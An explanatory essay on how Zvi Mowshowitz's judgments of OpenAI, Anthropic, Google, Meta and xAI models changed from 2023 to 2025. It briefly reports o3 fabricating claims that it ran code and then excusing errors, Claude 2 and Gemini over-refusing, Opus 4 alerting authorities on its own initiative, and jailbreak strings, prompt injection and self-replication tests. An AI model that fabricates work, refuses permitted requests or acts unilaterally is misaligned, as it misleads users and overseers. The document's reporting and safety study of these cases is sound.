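# How Zvi Mowshowitz's judgments of frontier AI labs and models changed, 2023 to 2025

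## The reviews, how they reach a verdict, and the order of the labs in 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which covers artificial intelligence (AI) every week and reviews most major new models. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose and code. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its day. Five American companies recur in the reviews: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and makes Llama; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok.

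AI is only part of what he writes about. Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023) is an interview with him mostly about how people and institutions go wrong. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI system could kill everyone, and he has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that Jaan Tallinn of Skype largely finances to lower that risk. He is also a heavy user of the models. He calls the everyday practical usefulness of an AI system, as distinct from its danger or long-run potential, "mundane utility", and he can rate a lab well on that and badly on safety.

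### What goes into a verdict

Mowshowitz usually starts a review with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models. He goes through the results in the lab's announcement, then those from outside testers. Next he considers other people's reactions and his own use of the model, which together make up what the field calls vibes. He also reads the system card (some labs call it a model card), in which the lab reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For a big release, this takes several posts. The first post of *GPT-5s Are Alive*, from August 2025, covered the basic facts, benchmarks and model card of OpenAI's GPT-5. The second covered outside reactions, and the third gave his own conclusions.

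How much should a score count? In *Grok 4 Various Things*, a July 2025 review, he advises against taking any one benchmark, or even an average of them, too seriously. He compares them to a person's SAT score: real information, which matters most before you know much else about the person, and which people can push up to a point without learning anything. A score far above what users find in practice is informative too, since it suggests that the lab trained for the test. (By then he was ordering the labs by how far he trusted their numbers.)

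Arena, a public leaderboard, works differently. A user types a request, sees two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one. Arena turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, where only the gap between two ratings matters:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is one model's rating minus the other's. If d = 0, each model should win half the votes. A model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of them, one with a 100-point lead about 64%, and one with a 20-point lead only about 53%, so two models can be several places apart on the board even when voters can hardly distinguish them.

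The journalist Benj Edwards, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, prefers this kind of voting to benchmarks because it captures what using a model is like. But voting can understate the gap between two models, because the weaker one is often good enough on ordinary requests, and votes on those requests don't measure what only the stronger one can do. In OpenAI's own comparison, people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, about 70% of the time, which the formula converts to a gap of about 147 points. Discussing that result in 2023, Mowshowitz called GPT-3.5 "obviously a vastly inferior system".

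The reactions Mowshowitz collects are the least rigorous part of his method, as he acknowledges. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, he describes gathering "representative and noteworthy" reactions as a tradition of his reviews, and explains that he had to cut more than usual for GPT-5 but tried to keep the proportions of the original sample. That addresses bias from his editing, but not bias from who replies. In *Claude Opus 4.5 Is the Best Model Available*, from late 2025, he calls his Twitter followers a "heavily biased sample" and says the same of his readers. He also insists there that he is not cherry-picking, since every reaction he cut was positive. The reactions he collects are decent evidence of what engaged, technically minded users think, but poor evidence of what everybody else thinks.

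He has also had money at stake. In 2023, while complaining about Google, he mentioned owning shares in Google and in Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Since the two companies are rivals and he was criticizing one of them, it is hard to see a bias from these holdings.

### Five labs in one sitting

The conversation is *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta*, a nearly three-hour episode of The Cognitive Revolution with the podcast's host Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before its release. The podcast's episode list dates it 2 August 2023, but Mowshowitz remarks that it will be August tomorrow, so they recorded it on 31 July. They organised it around "live players", meaning organisations able to change the course of AI development.

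Mowshowitz had no doubt that GPT-4 was the best model. He called it "the dominant model right now" and thought it would probably stay so for at least some months. He also thought it well below the median human in raw intelligence. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), had put GPT-4 at about the level of a well-read college undergraduate. Mowshowitz thought they disagreed because Leike had in mind average performance over a range of everyday questions, while he himself cared about potential, meaning what a mind can do with a hard problem if given time and support. He argued that a new graduate is useless on the first day of a job but can become very good at it. An undergraduate asked to work on aligning a model might eventually make some progress, he thought, but from GPT-4 "you would get nothing".

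Labenz wondered whether better memory and tools would close the gap. Mowshowitz thought they would make GPT-4 far more useful but would not fix its central weakness, because the model did well on things resembling its training data and failed when a task called for something original. He said he would more or less believe Leike about what the model could do at the time, but he chose to judge it by its potential because both the danger and the largest benefits depend on that.

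He still thought GPT-4 was a worthwhile product. He reckoned that if it could do an 80% good job of the easiest 80% of someone's work, it would free up about two thirds of their day and let them get three times as much done. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI, Amazon's Anthropic Investment, and the Roman Empire with Zvi Mowshowitz*, from that September, he put GPT-4's value to him over the alternatives at four figures a month or more, compared with the $20 he was paying.

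Mowshowitz's opinion of OpenAI as an organisation had improved, largely because of a comment Leike left on one of his blog posts. That summer the company had announced a "superalignment" team with a fifth of its computing power. Mowshowitz had understood the plan as building a human-level AI researcher to work on alignment, which seemed to him to mean building the very kind of system that was dangerous. Leike explained that the team expected somebody to build such a system within four years anyway and wanted to know how to align it by then. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that, if this was accurate, the project went from possibly harmful to clearly good, though he didn't expect Leike's ideas to work. He also didn't expect OpenAI to hold firm under pressure. He had publicly predicted that tests of GPT-5 would reveal a problem that everyone, if asked in advance, would call a reason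 not to release it, and that the company would patch the problem or explain it away and release the model anyway.

#### Anthropic

He would have picked Anthropic over OpenAI, other things equal, if only one of them could exist. Anthropic had built a culture that took the danger of AI seriously, but it had also turned a two-company race into a three-company race and was raising a great deal of money to compete. He therefore found it "really hard to know the sign" of its effect on the world.

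He had similarly mixed feelings about its main technical idea. In constitutional AI, a model learns from judgments that an AI makes using a written list of principles, which replaces much of the human feedback that other labs pay for. Mowshowitz thought this was very good for systems at GPT-4's level but expected it to fail for systems smarter than people. He was also unimpressed by the current version, describing Claude 2 as "scared of its own shadow". He theorized that this happened because the principles tell the model to choose the answer that is least racist, or least harmful in some other way, without setting a point at which an answer is harmless enough. With dozens of such rules, he thought, refusing becomes the safest choice.

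Labenz offered a counterexample. Researchers had just found nonsense strings of characters that got most leading models to comply with forbidden requests, but the strings worked on Claude only about 2% of the time. Mowshowitz called that promising but far from conclusive, because the researchers had developed the strings against a different model. He thought the proper test would be to develop new ones against Claude. Even so, he opened Claude 2 first, and if it refused, he could paste the request into GPT-4 ten seconds later.

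On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz also asked Mowshowitz whether someone like himself should take a job at Anthropic testing models for dangerous behaviour. Mowshowitz gave a guarded yes. He said such work could be "very positive" if the person stuck to alignment, stood up to irresponsible colleagues, and was ready to quit immediately and explain why publicly. Applicants should be sceptical and question the company as hard as it questioned them. Mowshowitz himself would still not work on making models more capable at any lab, or give a lab his ideas for doing so. He also thought it would be a major mistake for the few people who could lead a research effort, or who really understood the hard part of the problem, to join an existing organisation as individuals. They should start a new one, or at least a new branch.

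#### Google, Meta and xAI

Labenz thought Google DeepMind was performing at full strength, publishing one research paper after another. Mowshowitz judged Google by its products, and said that its chatbot "Bard still sucks" months after GPT-4's release. When he pasted an article into Google Docs and asked the new assistant there for a summary, it replied that it couldn't help with that. He owned Google shares and worried that the company was disorganized, but he also wanted AI development to slow down, so he wasn't sure how much he minded. He would test Google by whether its next model, Gemini, could equal GPT-4 now that the company knew what it had to match.

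Mowshowitz judged Meta most harshly. It had just released Llama 2 with its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download, run and alter it. He called creating frontier models and releasing them this way "the worst thing you can do". He granted that Llama 2 itself might pose no immediate danger, but argued that its release set a precedent and fostered a community that would demand the same treatment for later, dangerous models. He expected that anyone could then strip out those models' safeguards, which he had heard took a few days with Llama 2, and that Chinese companies that Washington was trying to hold back with export controls would have free access. So he said that "one individual American company scares me more than all of China right now". He thought China had restricted its own language models and was well behind.

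Mowshowitz was reassured that Meta was "not very good at this". Labenz thought that was harsh, because Llama 2 roughly matched GPT-3.5, which no other open model had come near, and its training curves had not flattened out. Mowshowitz accepted that Meta might have something better in house. He should have given that possibility more weight, because his comfort about Meta depended entirely on its models being weak.

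Musk had only just announced xAI, and Mowshowitz thought its stated plan for safe AI made no sense when read closely. He expected the engineers to ignore Musk's suggestions, as he said people at OpenAI had once done, and left open whether the company would raise enough money to matter.

The labs had also just made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that these were "cheap talk", but that people underrate cheap talk. He said that with the government's blessing, the companies could coordinate on safety without fear of antitrust suits, and their executives could justify caution to shareholders. Still, the commitments had no enforcement and little concrete content, and he was waiting to see some.

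### Gemini 1.0

Google's answer to GPT-4 arrived in December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra, the largest; Pro, which went into Bard at once; and Nano, for phones. In his "Gemini 1.0" review, Mowshowitz tried to place Ultra on a scale of GPTs. He averaged the published benchmark scores, using only the tests for which GPT-3.5 had a result, and got 61 for GPT-3.5, 79.05 for GPT-4 and 80.1 for Ultra. He prints the answer without the working, but a straight line through the two OpenAI models reproduces it. Half a GPT is worth 79.05 − 61 = 18.05 points, and Ultra leads GPT-4 by 1.05, so

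4 + 0.5 × 1.05 / 18.05 ≈ 4.03.

He then raised the figure to 4.1, reasoning that gains count for more near the top of a test and assuming that Google had not picked benchmarks to favor its own model. On the same line, 4.1 would require a lead of about 3.6 points, more than three times Ultra's actual lead. One way to give more weight to gains near the top is to count the share of errors removed instead of points gained, but that brings the figure only to about 4.04, so the rest of the increase is judgment. The 4.1 is also hard to reconcile with his next remark, that he still expected GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's updated version, to lead in practical text use.

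Mowshowitz had reasons to distrust Gemini Ultra's scores. Google advertised Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, a large set of exam questions across many subjects, with 90.04% against the experts' 89.8%. He was sarcastic about how conveniently the score landed just above theirs. Google had the model reason through each question up to 32 times and take the consensus answer if there was enough agreement. Under the ordinary procedure, with five worked examples and one attempt, Ultra did worse than GPT-4, and GPT-4 could reach 89% with clever prompting. Google had also published a video in which Gemini appeared to respond live to a camera and a voice, when its staff had fed the model still pictures and written prompts. Mowshowitz at first underestimated how misleading this was, then corrected his post to say "Shame on Google on several levels."

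Mowshowitz wrote that he treats how honestly DeepMind reports capabilities as a sign of how committed it is to safety, and that he saw worrying signs here. The precautions themselves didn't bother him much either way. He thought the most useful one was releasing the harmless Pro first and using the time to tune Ultra, though Google had not labelled this a precaution. Google was not alone in overselling. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* groups the Ultra launch with launches from OpenAI and Anthropic whose claims call for scepticism. Mowshowitz also endorsed another commentator's view that a model only slightly better than GPT-4 was slight evidence against the acceleration in AI progress that many people had feared.

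Mowshowitz never ranked the five labs in 2023, but his comments imply an order. OpenAI was first on capability throughout the year. Anthropic was second in the summer, but by December Google had a better claim to second place. Mowshowitz called Google the only rival that "might be in the game" and thought the closest anyone else had come was Claude's longer context window. Google's claim rested on what Gemini Ultra was expected to do, because Gemini Pro, the model people could use, was clearly behind GPT-4. Meta trailed at about the level of GPT-3.5, and xAI had shown nothing when he discussed it. On trust, Anthropic was slightly ahead of OpenAI, and Google ranked behind both after the Gemini video came out. Meta was last, below even xAI, because it already had models to give away.

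## 2024: Claude becomes his first choice, and the labs' promises come under scrutiny

Google began selling access to Gemini Ultra in February 2024 through a paid chatbot, Gemini Advanced. A month later Anthropic released Claude 3 in three sizes: Opus (the largest), Sonnet and Haiku. In *On Claude 3.0*, Mowshowitz (2024) put Opus in the same class as GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced. He thought it could plausibly be the best model for many practical uses, and reported that others particularly praised its coding and creative writing. By then he was paying for all three services. He planned to ask both Gemini and Claude his questions for a while and compare the answers, and had a gut feeling that he would end up using Gemini.

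The early evidence for Opus was mixed. Anthropic had mostly compared it with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant compiled scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo and found that it beat Opus on every test both had taken. Mowshowitz had noticed Anthropic's footnote about those higher scores, but he doubted that the company was gaming benchmarks. He also expected Opus to rate above GPT-4 on Arena, based on Anthropic's own preference tests. This proved correct by 27 March, when Willison noted that Claude 3 had passed GPT-4 there for the first time. Understanding AI's *Claude 3*, a review based on a fixed set of challenges, rated Claude 3 level with GPT-4 but Gemini Ultra below GPT-4 Turbo, so Mowshowitz probably leaned towards Gemini out of personal taste.

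In *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, which he wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, Mowshowitz called Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro "an excellent 4-level model", meaning one in GPT-4's class. Its main advantage was its context window, which let it take in one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, against 200,000 for Claude 3. Arena's voters ranked Gemini between GPT-4o and Opus. Mowshowitz thought they overrated GPT-4o and underrated Opus for his purposes, and would have placed all three close together. Opus usually gave him the best answers, but he often used something else because Opus was slow.

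### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 20 June, fixed that. Anthropic said it was twice as fast as Opus, which matched Mowshowitz's experience. By Willison's comparison, it cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $15 and $75 for Opus and $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. In his review that month, Mowshowitz wrote that "Claude is now clearly best". He had already narrowly preferred Opus for his own work, and he now thought Claude's lead was larger. He would recommend something else only to people who needed a smaller model or one with open weights.

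Coding was another reason. In an internal evaluation, Anthropic gave its models open-source codebases, each with a plain-language request to fix a bug or add a feature, and counted a problem as solved only if the final code passed every test. *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reports that the new model solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Opus, 21% for the older Sonnet and 17% for Haiku. Outsiders couldn't rerun the evaluation, and Mowshowitz had not yet tried the model for coding himself, so he was relying on Anthropic and other users. He said he had high trust in Anthropic not to game its benchmarks.

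Mowshowitz was less reliable on Arena, where his forecast of the overall ranking was wrong. Anthropic's expert raters had preferred the new Sonnet to Opus as much as 82% of the time in law, and 73% in finance and philosophy. He expected Arena's voters to see a smaller difference, with a win rate of around 60%, but thought this would be enough for first place. On the Elo scale, 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70 points over Opus and 82% to about 263. Five days after the release, VentureBeat's *Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet surges to top of AI rankings* reported that Sonnet was first for coding and for hard prompts but second overall, behind GPT-4o. That split fits the idea that ordinary requests hide differences between strong models.

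Other reviewers disagreed about how big the advance was. Willison thought Sonnet was probably the best model available. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic and Google's new mid-sized models are on par with GPT-4o*, saw big price cuts but only small gains in performance. Mowshowitz had an answer to that: scores can't rise much when they are already near 100%. Opus had 86.8% on MMLU, for example, which left at most 13.2 points to gain. A later measure partly supports each of them. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives the model 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group derives from many benchmarks, and ranks it first of the 60 models it tracked at the time of release. But GPT-4o has 128 and Opus 126, on a scale where the best model now has 173. Mowshowitz had the order right, though the narrow gap suits Lee's "on par" better than "clearly best". (The index takes no account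 of speed or price, which were much of his case.)

He expected only Google or OpenAI to threaten Sonnet's lead any time soon. He also doubted that OpenAI could make its models much more intelligent before it finished the one it hoped to call GPT-5. That forecast proved wrong less than three months later, when OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September. He was more accurate in dismissing the other labs. Epoch AI's index puts the December version of xAI's Grok-2 level with the June version of Sonnet.

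Meta's Llama 3 was never a candidate for first place. When Mowshowitz reviewed Gemini 1.5, Google's small, cheap Gemini 1.5 Flash outranked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on Arena, and every model above Flash came from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. He saw open weights as the main reason to choose a model like Llama. In December he still thought the top labs, particularly Anthropic and OpenAI, had "special sauce" that others could not copy with computing power alone. But by then the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released V3, an open model that made him think open models were more competitive than they had looked.

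### Had Anthropic promised not to push the frontier?

Many people who feared AI had supported Anthropic, believing it would not release models more capable than its rivals'. The release of Claude 3 started an argument about whether the company had ever promised this. According to participants in the LessWrong discussion, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had understood from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had talked with Amodei in October 2022 and come away with the similar impression that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but sell only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first.

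Critics also pointed to a leaked pitch deck, in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Gwern saw no contradiction, since a company can train the best model without releasing it. Another participant doubted that investors would put in billions after hearing that the company would never sell a better product than its main competitor.

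An Anthropic employee recalled the strategy differently. Before joining, this person had understood it as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research, and had never heard that Anthropic would stay behind competitors. The company had also had a written Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, which lets it scale up only as fast as it can put safety measures in place but sets no limit based on what competitors have released. The critics replied that Anthropic had never presented the policy as a change, so people who believed in the older promise had assumed the two were compatible.

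In March, Mowshowitz couldn't find a source for the promise either, though he remembered hearing about it many times. He considered Claude 3 a modest advance at most and therefore no flagrant violation, but he wrote that Anthropic had "put a lot of effort into implying that which is not". By June he had no doubt that Anthropic was advancing the frontier, and the company advertised in its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announcement that the model "raises the industry bar for intelligence". After looking into the history, he concluded that Anthropic had said it would try to avoid advancing the frontier and saw doing so as a cost, but had made no hard promise. As far as he knew, it had broken no hard commitment, but it had shown that it was willing to "give impressions of what they intended to do, and then do otherwise".

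His distinction between commitments and impressions is sound as advice, because anyone who had relied only on Anthropic's written commitments would not have been surprised in June. It is weaker as a defence of Anthropic, which benefited from a belief it could have corrected in a sentence. Moskovitz's account, if accurate, also describes a spoken assurance, which is more than an impression even if nobody could enforce it.

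The written policy also has weaknesses. If a model crosses a danger threshold, one of Anthropic's first steps is a "thorough analysis" of whether the test was too conservative, and critics complained that the policy doesn't specify who does this or how. Mowshowitz had written in March that such policies depend on companies following their spirit as well as their letter. The dispute over the frontier is some evidence of how Anthropic treats the spirit of its commitments.

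He was less sure how much harm the releases did. Goldman (2024), in *Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI heats up*, noted that Sonnet came just a month after GPT-4o and took this as a sign of intense competition between the companies. Mowshowitz didn't believe that Anthropic had no effect on the race, but he found it plausible that the effect was small, because OpenAI and Google might already have been going as fast as they could.

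### What Google and Anthropic disclosed

Mowshowitz had accused Google of misleading people about Gemini in December 2023, but by the following summer he was holding the company up as an example to Anthropic. For Gemini 1.5, Google had let outside experts test the model for weeks with its safety features turned down or off. Its own staff had tested whether the model could spread copies of itself. The model managed 56% of the intermediate steps but never a whole task. Google also published poor results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Mowshowitz complained that Google should have predicted the model's abilities before training and that its process included no monitoring during training. He also repeatedly asked where the results of some tests were. Overall, though, he was happy with what Google had done for a model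 at this level.

Anthropic published much less about Sonnet. It rated the model ASL-2, a level on its own danger scale that meant no capabilities were too worrying yet. Its policy requires the full set of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods), and Anthropic said Sonnet had not reached that threshold. A model could therefore improve from 38% to 64% on autonomous coding without triggering the tests. Mowshowitz doubted that there was any real safety problem, but thought Anthropic had missed a chance to set a better example. He praised it for letting the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, test Sonnet before release. Google DeepMind had done the same with its model, and he hoped this would put pressure on OpenAI.

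### OpenAI loses its safety leaders

In 2023 a comment from Jan Leike about OpenAI's superalignment team had improved Mowshowitz's opinion of the company. In May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Leike resigned, along with the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever had been one of the board members behind the brief firing of chief executive Sam Altman six months earlier. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months. Aaronson, who had worked on the superalignment team, confirmed in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting it up among other teams.

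OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. TechCrunch reported that the company often refused requests for even a fraction of this. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that the promise might amount to quite little by 2027, because the companies' use of computing power was growing exponentially. That makes the failure look worse, since the promise was becoming easier to keep. The failure also shows the limits of the rule Mowshowitz would apply to Anthropic a month later. This commitment was public and had a number in it, which made the failure easier to see, but OpenAI still didn't honour it.

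Then the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed why former employees had said so little. OpenAI required people who left to sign a release within 60 days or lose equity they had already earned. The release banned them for life from criticizing the company or mentioning the ban. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed and would fix it. Mowshowitz didn't believe that Altman hadn't known. He also thought it proved little that OpenAI had never taken back equity, because nearly everyone had signed. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth to remain free to speak.

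Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also answered Leike at length. They cited their work on releasing GPT-4 safely and their Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and accepted that safety work might delay future releases. Mowshowitz found nothing new in this. He called the affair "quite bad", even though he thought the superalignment team's approach would have failed. He worried about what it revealed about OpenAI's leadership, and that he could no longer take the silence of former staff as reassurance. He was still following the fallout in June in *OpenAI #8*, which covers the fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal and a letter calling for a way for employees to raise the alarm.

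### The o1 system card

Unlike earlier models, OpenAI's o1 reasoned through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had trained it to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz thought the full version, released on 5 December, was a good model. But in the system card it often did worse than September's preview, which made no sense to him. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that staff had run the tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier version that was worse at following instructions.

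Mowshowitz called this "really, really, really not okay" in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. OpenAI (2024) allows itself to release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower. It rated o1 medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. Testing a weaker version can show the least risk a model poses, but applying the rule requires evidence that the risk is no higher than medium.

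METR, an independent evaluator, had apparently tested something closer to the released o1. It found that the model performed about as well as people given two hours per task, and that about 70% of its failures were probably spurious, such as misusing the tools provided. Mowshowitz thought simple fixes might raise the two hours to four or more. He still would have been surprised if o1 deserved a "high" rating, but he worried more that a later, truly dangerous model could get through in the same way. Roon argued in OpenAI's defence that progress was now so fast that the company had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify safety, not show off abilities. Mowshowitz thought that was exactly why the tests should cover the released model. He sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to it, but had received no substantive answer two days later.

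### Sonnet, o3 and the pace of AI

A year earlier, Mowshowitz had endorsed the view that Gemini was slight evidence against an acceleration in AI. Sonnet shifted his view in the other direction. An Anthropic employee reported that it was saving colleagues hours of coding and had changed some of the best engineers' estimates of how soon AI would match people. Critics said this was just people using good tools. Mowshowitz agreed that it was not yet recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. But if Sonnet really had sped up engineering inside Anthropic, he wrote, "that is how it begins".

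On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. It reached a rating of 2727 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, which would rank it about 175th among human competitors. It also solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which created the test, had expected that score to take about a year longer. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test general intelligence, o3 scored up to 87.5%, though it could cost more than $1,000 per puzzle. Some people objected that OpenAI had trained o3 on about 300 of the public practice puzzles. Mowshowitz thought training on them was sensible, and noted that the previous record-holders had trained on far more.

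In *o3, Oh My*, he concluded that o3 was almost certainly not artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. But he thought it might be at that level in coding, and that if so, other intellectual work was probably not far behind. OpenAI's staff stressed that only three months had passed since o1. He put the real gap at four or five months, because OpenAI had tested o1-preview for safety before announcing it but was only starting to test o3 when it announced that model. He still called the pace "scary fast".

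He welcomed OpenAI's invitation to outside safety researchers but thought testing should have begun during training. He was confident that training o3 without that testing had been more than 90% safe, and he thought 99% was a reasonable claim, but he would not go as far as 99.9%. He didn't think anyone should take even a small chance of catastrophe.

He expected the next jump of this size to take longer, unless o3 itself sped up research. OpenAI could not keep multiplying what it spent on each question, and the easiest improvements from a new method come first. If OpenAI had trained o3 mainly on o1's output, which he didn't know, he would call that a form of "slow takeoff". The term usually means that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which is still far faster than anything in history. He told readers that they already seemed to be in a slow takeoff.

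Some of those readers were unconvinced. One replied that even a model as good at everything as o3 was at mathematics would fall well short of AGI, because it had no long-term memory, could not keep learning, and had not shown that it could handle messy, open-ended work. Another, a professional programmer, said that Claude 3.5 and its rivals almost never solved the problems that came up in everyday work.

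## January to July 2025: missing safety reports and doubts about benchmarks

Mowshowitz ended 2024 calling the pace of AI "scary fast", but early in 2025 xAI's Grok 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the cost of running o3 made it more plausible to him that progress was stalling. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was very good at coding, but he didn't think it was a big leap. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which persuaded him that the improvements would continue and that Google could build a top large model as well as a top small one.

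He now ranked Gemini first for reasoning and raw intelligence. He still recommended Claude for conversation and for coding that wasn't especially tricky, because he found Gemini censorious, unfriendly and unwilling to take a stand. The replies he collected were the most positive he had seen for any model, and several people told him Gemini was the first to manage some task they tried on every new release.

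Gemini also led Arena by 40 points, which means voters would prefer it to the runner-up about 56% of the time. Mowshowitz wrote that it "blows the competition away". The lead was large compared with the usual gaps at the top of the board, but his phrase overstates the difference a voter would notice. Arena was also weak evidence by his own standards. In the same review he complained that Arena badly underrated Claude 3.7, and by July he thought Google was making Gemini worse by focusing too much on Arena.

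### Google's missing system card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, as it had done with Gemini 2.0. Mowshowitz, who a year earlier had cited Google's report on Gemini 1.5 as an example for Anthropic to follow, was "highly disappointed". The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought the omission set a bad norm but was not yet a concern. Mowshowitz replied that he didn't know whether it was a concern, and that this was the problem. Thomas Woodside, another critic he quoted, based his worry on Anthropic's tests on biological weapons, in which help from Claude improved people's results by a factor of 2.1. Anthropic took a factor of 2.8 as the limit of acceptable risk. Google's stronger model might already exceed a limit like that, and outsiders couldn't tell.

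Mowshowitz blamed incompetence, not malice. He pointed out that Google says little about any of its products, and that people without a subscription could open the Gemini app and see no sign of the new model. His explanation was generous, since Google had shown with Gemini 1.5 that it knew how to write a long safety report and had now omitted one twice in a row.

Whether Google also broke its word depends on two promises, which Nolan (2025) summarizes in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. At the White House in July 2023, several leading companies promised to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group promised to disclose what their models could do and what people should not use them for, and to be open about their risk assessments. Neither promise came with a deadline,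 and under the Seoul text companies may withhold commercially sensitive information.

Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and a fuller one at the end of the month. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. It can defend that answer because the commitments set no deadline for publication, but people had been using the model for weeks before they could read anything about its risks. Mowshowitz had complained in 2023 that the White House commitments had little concrete content, and a publication deadline is one example of what they lacked.

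### GPT-4.1 and o3

On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers only. In *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, Mowshowitz mainly recommended the smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, which gave most of the full model's performance for a fifth of the price. When Epoch AI tested both on a set of PhD-level science questions, the full model scored 67% and mini scored 66%.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, and Mowshowitz found no mention of safety in what it did publish. A spokesperson explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). This is a fair excuse under the White House wording, because stronger models were already public. Mowshowitz agreed that the release was fine for practical purposes, but he hated the precedent. A cheaper, faster model can create new risks by making some harmful project worth the money, and he could only assume that OpenAI had applied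 its usual safeguards. Even one sentence saying the company had run its tests and found nothing new would have been better.

The full version of o3 came out two days later. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, Mowshowitz expected to use the model for most things, mainly because it could search the web, run code or examine an image without being told when to, and could combine these steps. He kept Gemini for very long files and for hard reasoning without tools, and Claude for any task it could clearly handle.

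Mowshowitz found "a lot to love" in o3's system card, above all that OpenAI had published it on time when Google had not. The card also included work by outside evaluators such as METR, but METR said it had relatively little time with the model, and Mowshowitz thought the testing period was clearly inadequate. He was also nervous about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the company had issued a new version two days before o3, dropping some areas of testing, and then found that o3 did not reach the new "High" threshold in any category. As to whether OpenAI would simply rewrite the framework if it stood in the way of a release, he believed the answer was no, but added that "if it was yes, I wouldn't know".

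The card also showed that o3 made things up much more often than o1. The research group Transluce tested a pre-release version without a coding tool and found 71 conversations in which it claimed to have run code on its own laptop. In one, it gave a supposedly prime number that was divisible by 3, then blamed the mistake on a typing error and a clipboard glitch.

Mowshowitz returned to the subject in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. He was still using o3 for most of his queries, and wrote that it didn't seem to lie to him, perhaps because of his custom instructions and the amount of his writing in its training data. He then added that o3 had invented details about summer camps right after he hit send. He considers himself very good at spotting this, so the episode is a caution against relying on anyone's impressions of a model, including his. He saw an advantage in lies this implausible, because they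 warn people about the problem early. He feared that if labs punished only the deceptions they could detect, they would train models to deceive in ways they couldn't detect.

### Anthropic's card and its changed rules

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. The 120-page *System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first to include detailed assessments of a model's alignment and welfare. In *Claude 4 You*, a series of posts on the release, Mowshowitz called the card a "treasure trove" because Anthropic reported the strange things Opus 4 could do under provocation and what caused them. For instance, it might alert the authorities if a user gave it tools, told it to take initiative and then asked it to fake the data for a drug study.

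He also approved of Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards, the next level up on its danger scale, after the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons. *Claude 4 You* also records that someone jailbroke the model on the first day, at least for basic requests. *Claude 4 You* rated Opus 4 "probably the best model available today" for people who didn't care about price or speed. Mowshowitz saw a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and would not count Grok as a contender until xAI proved it was one.

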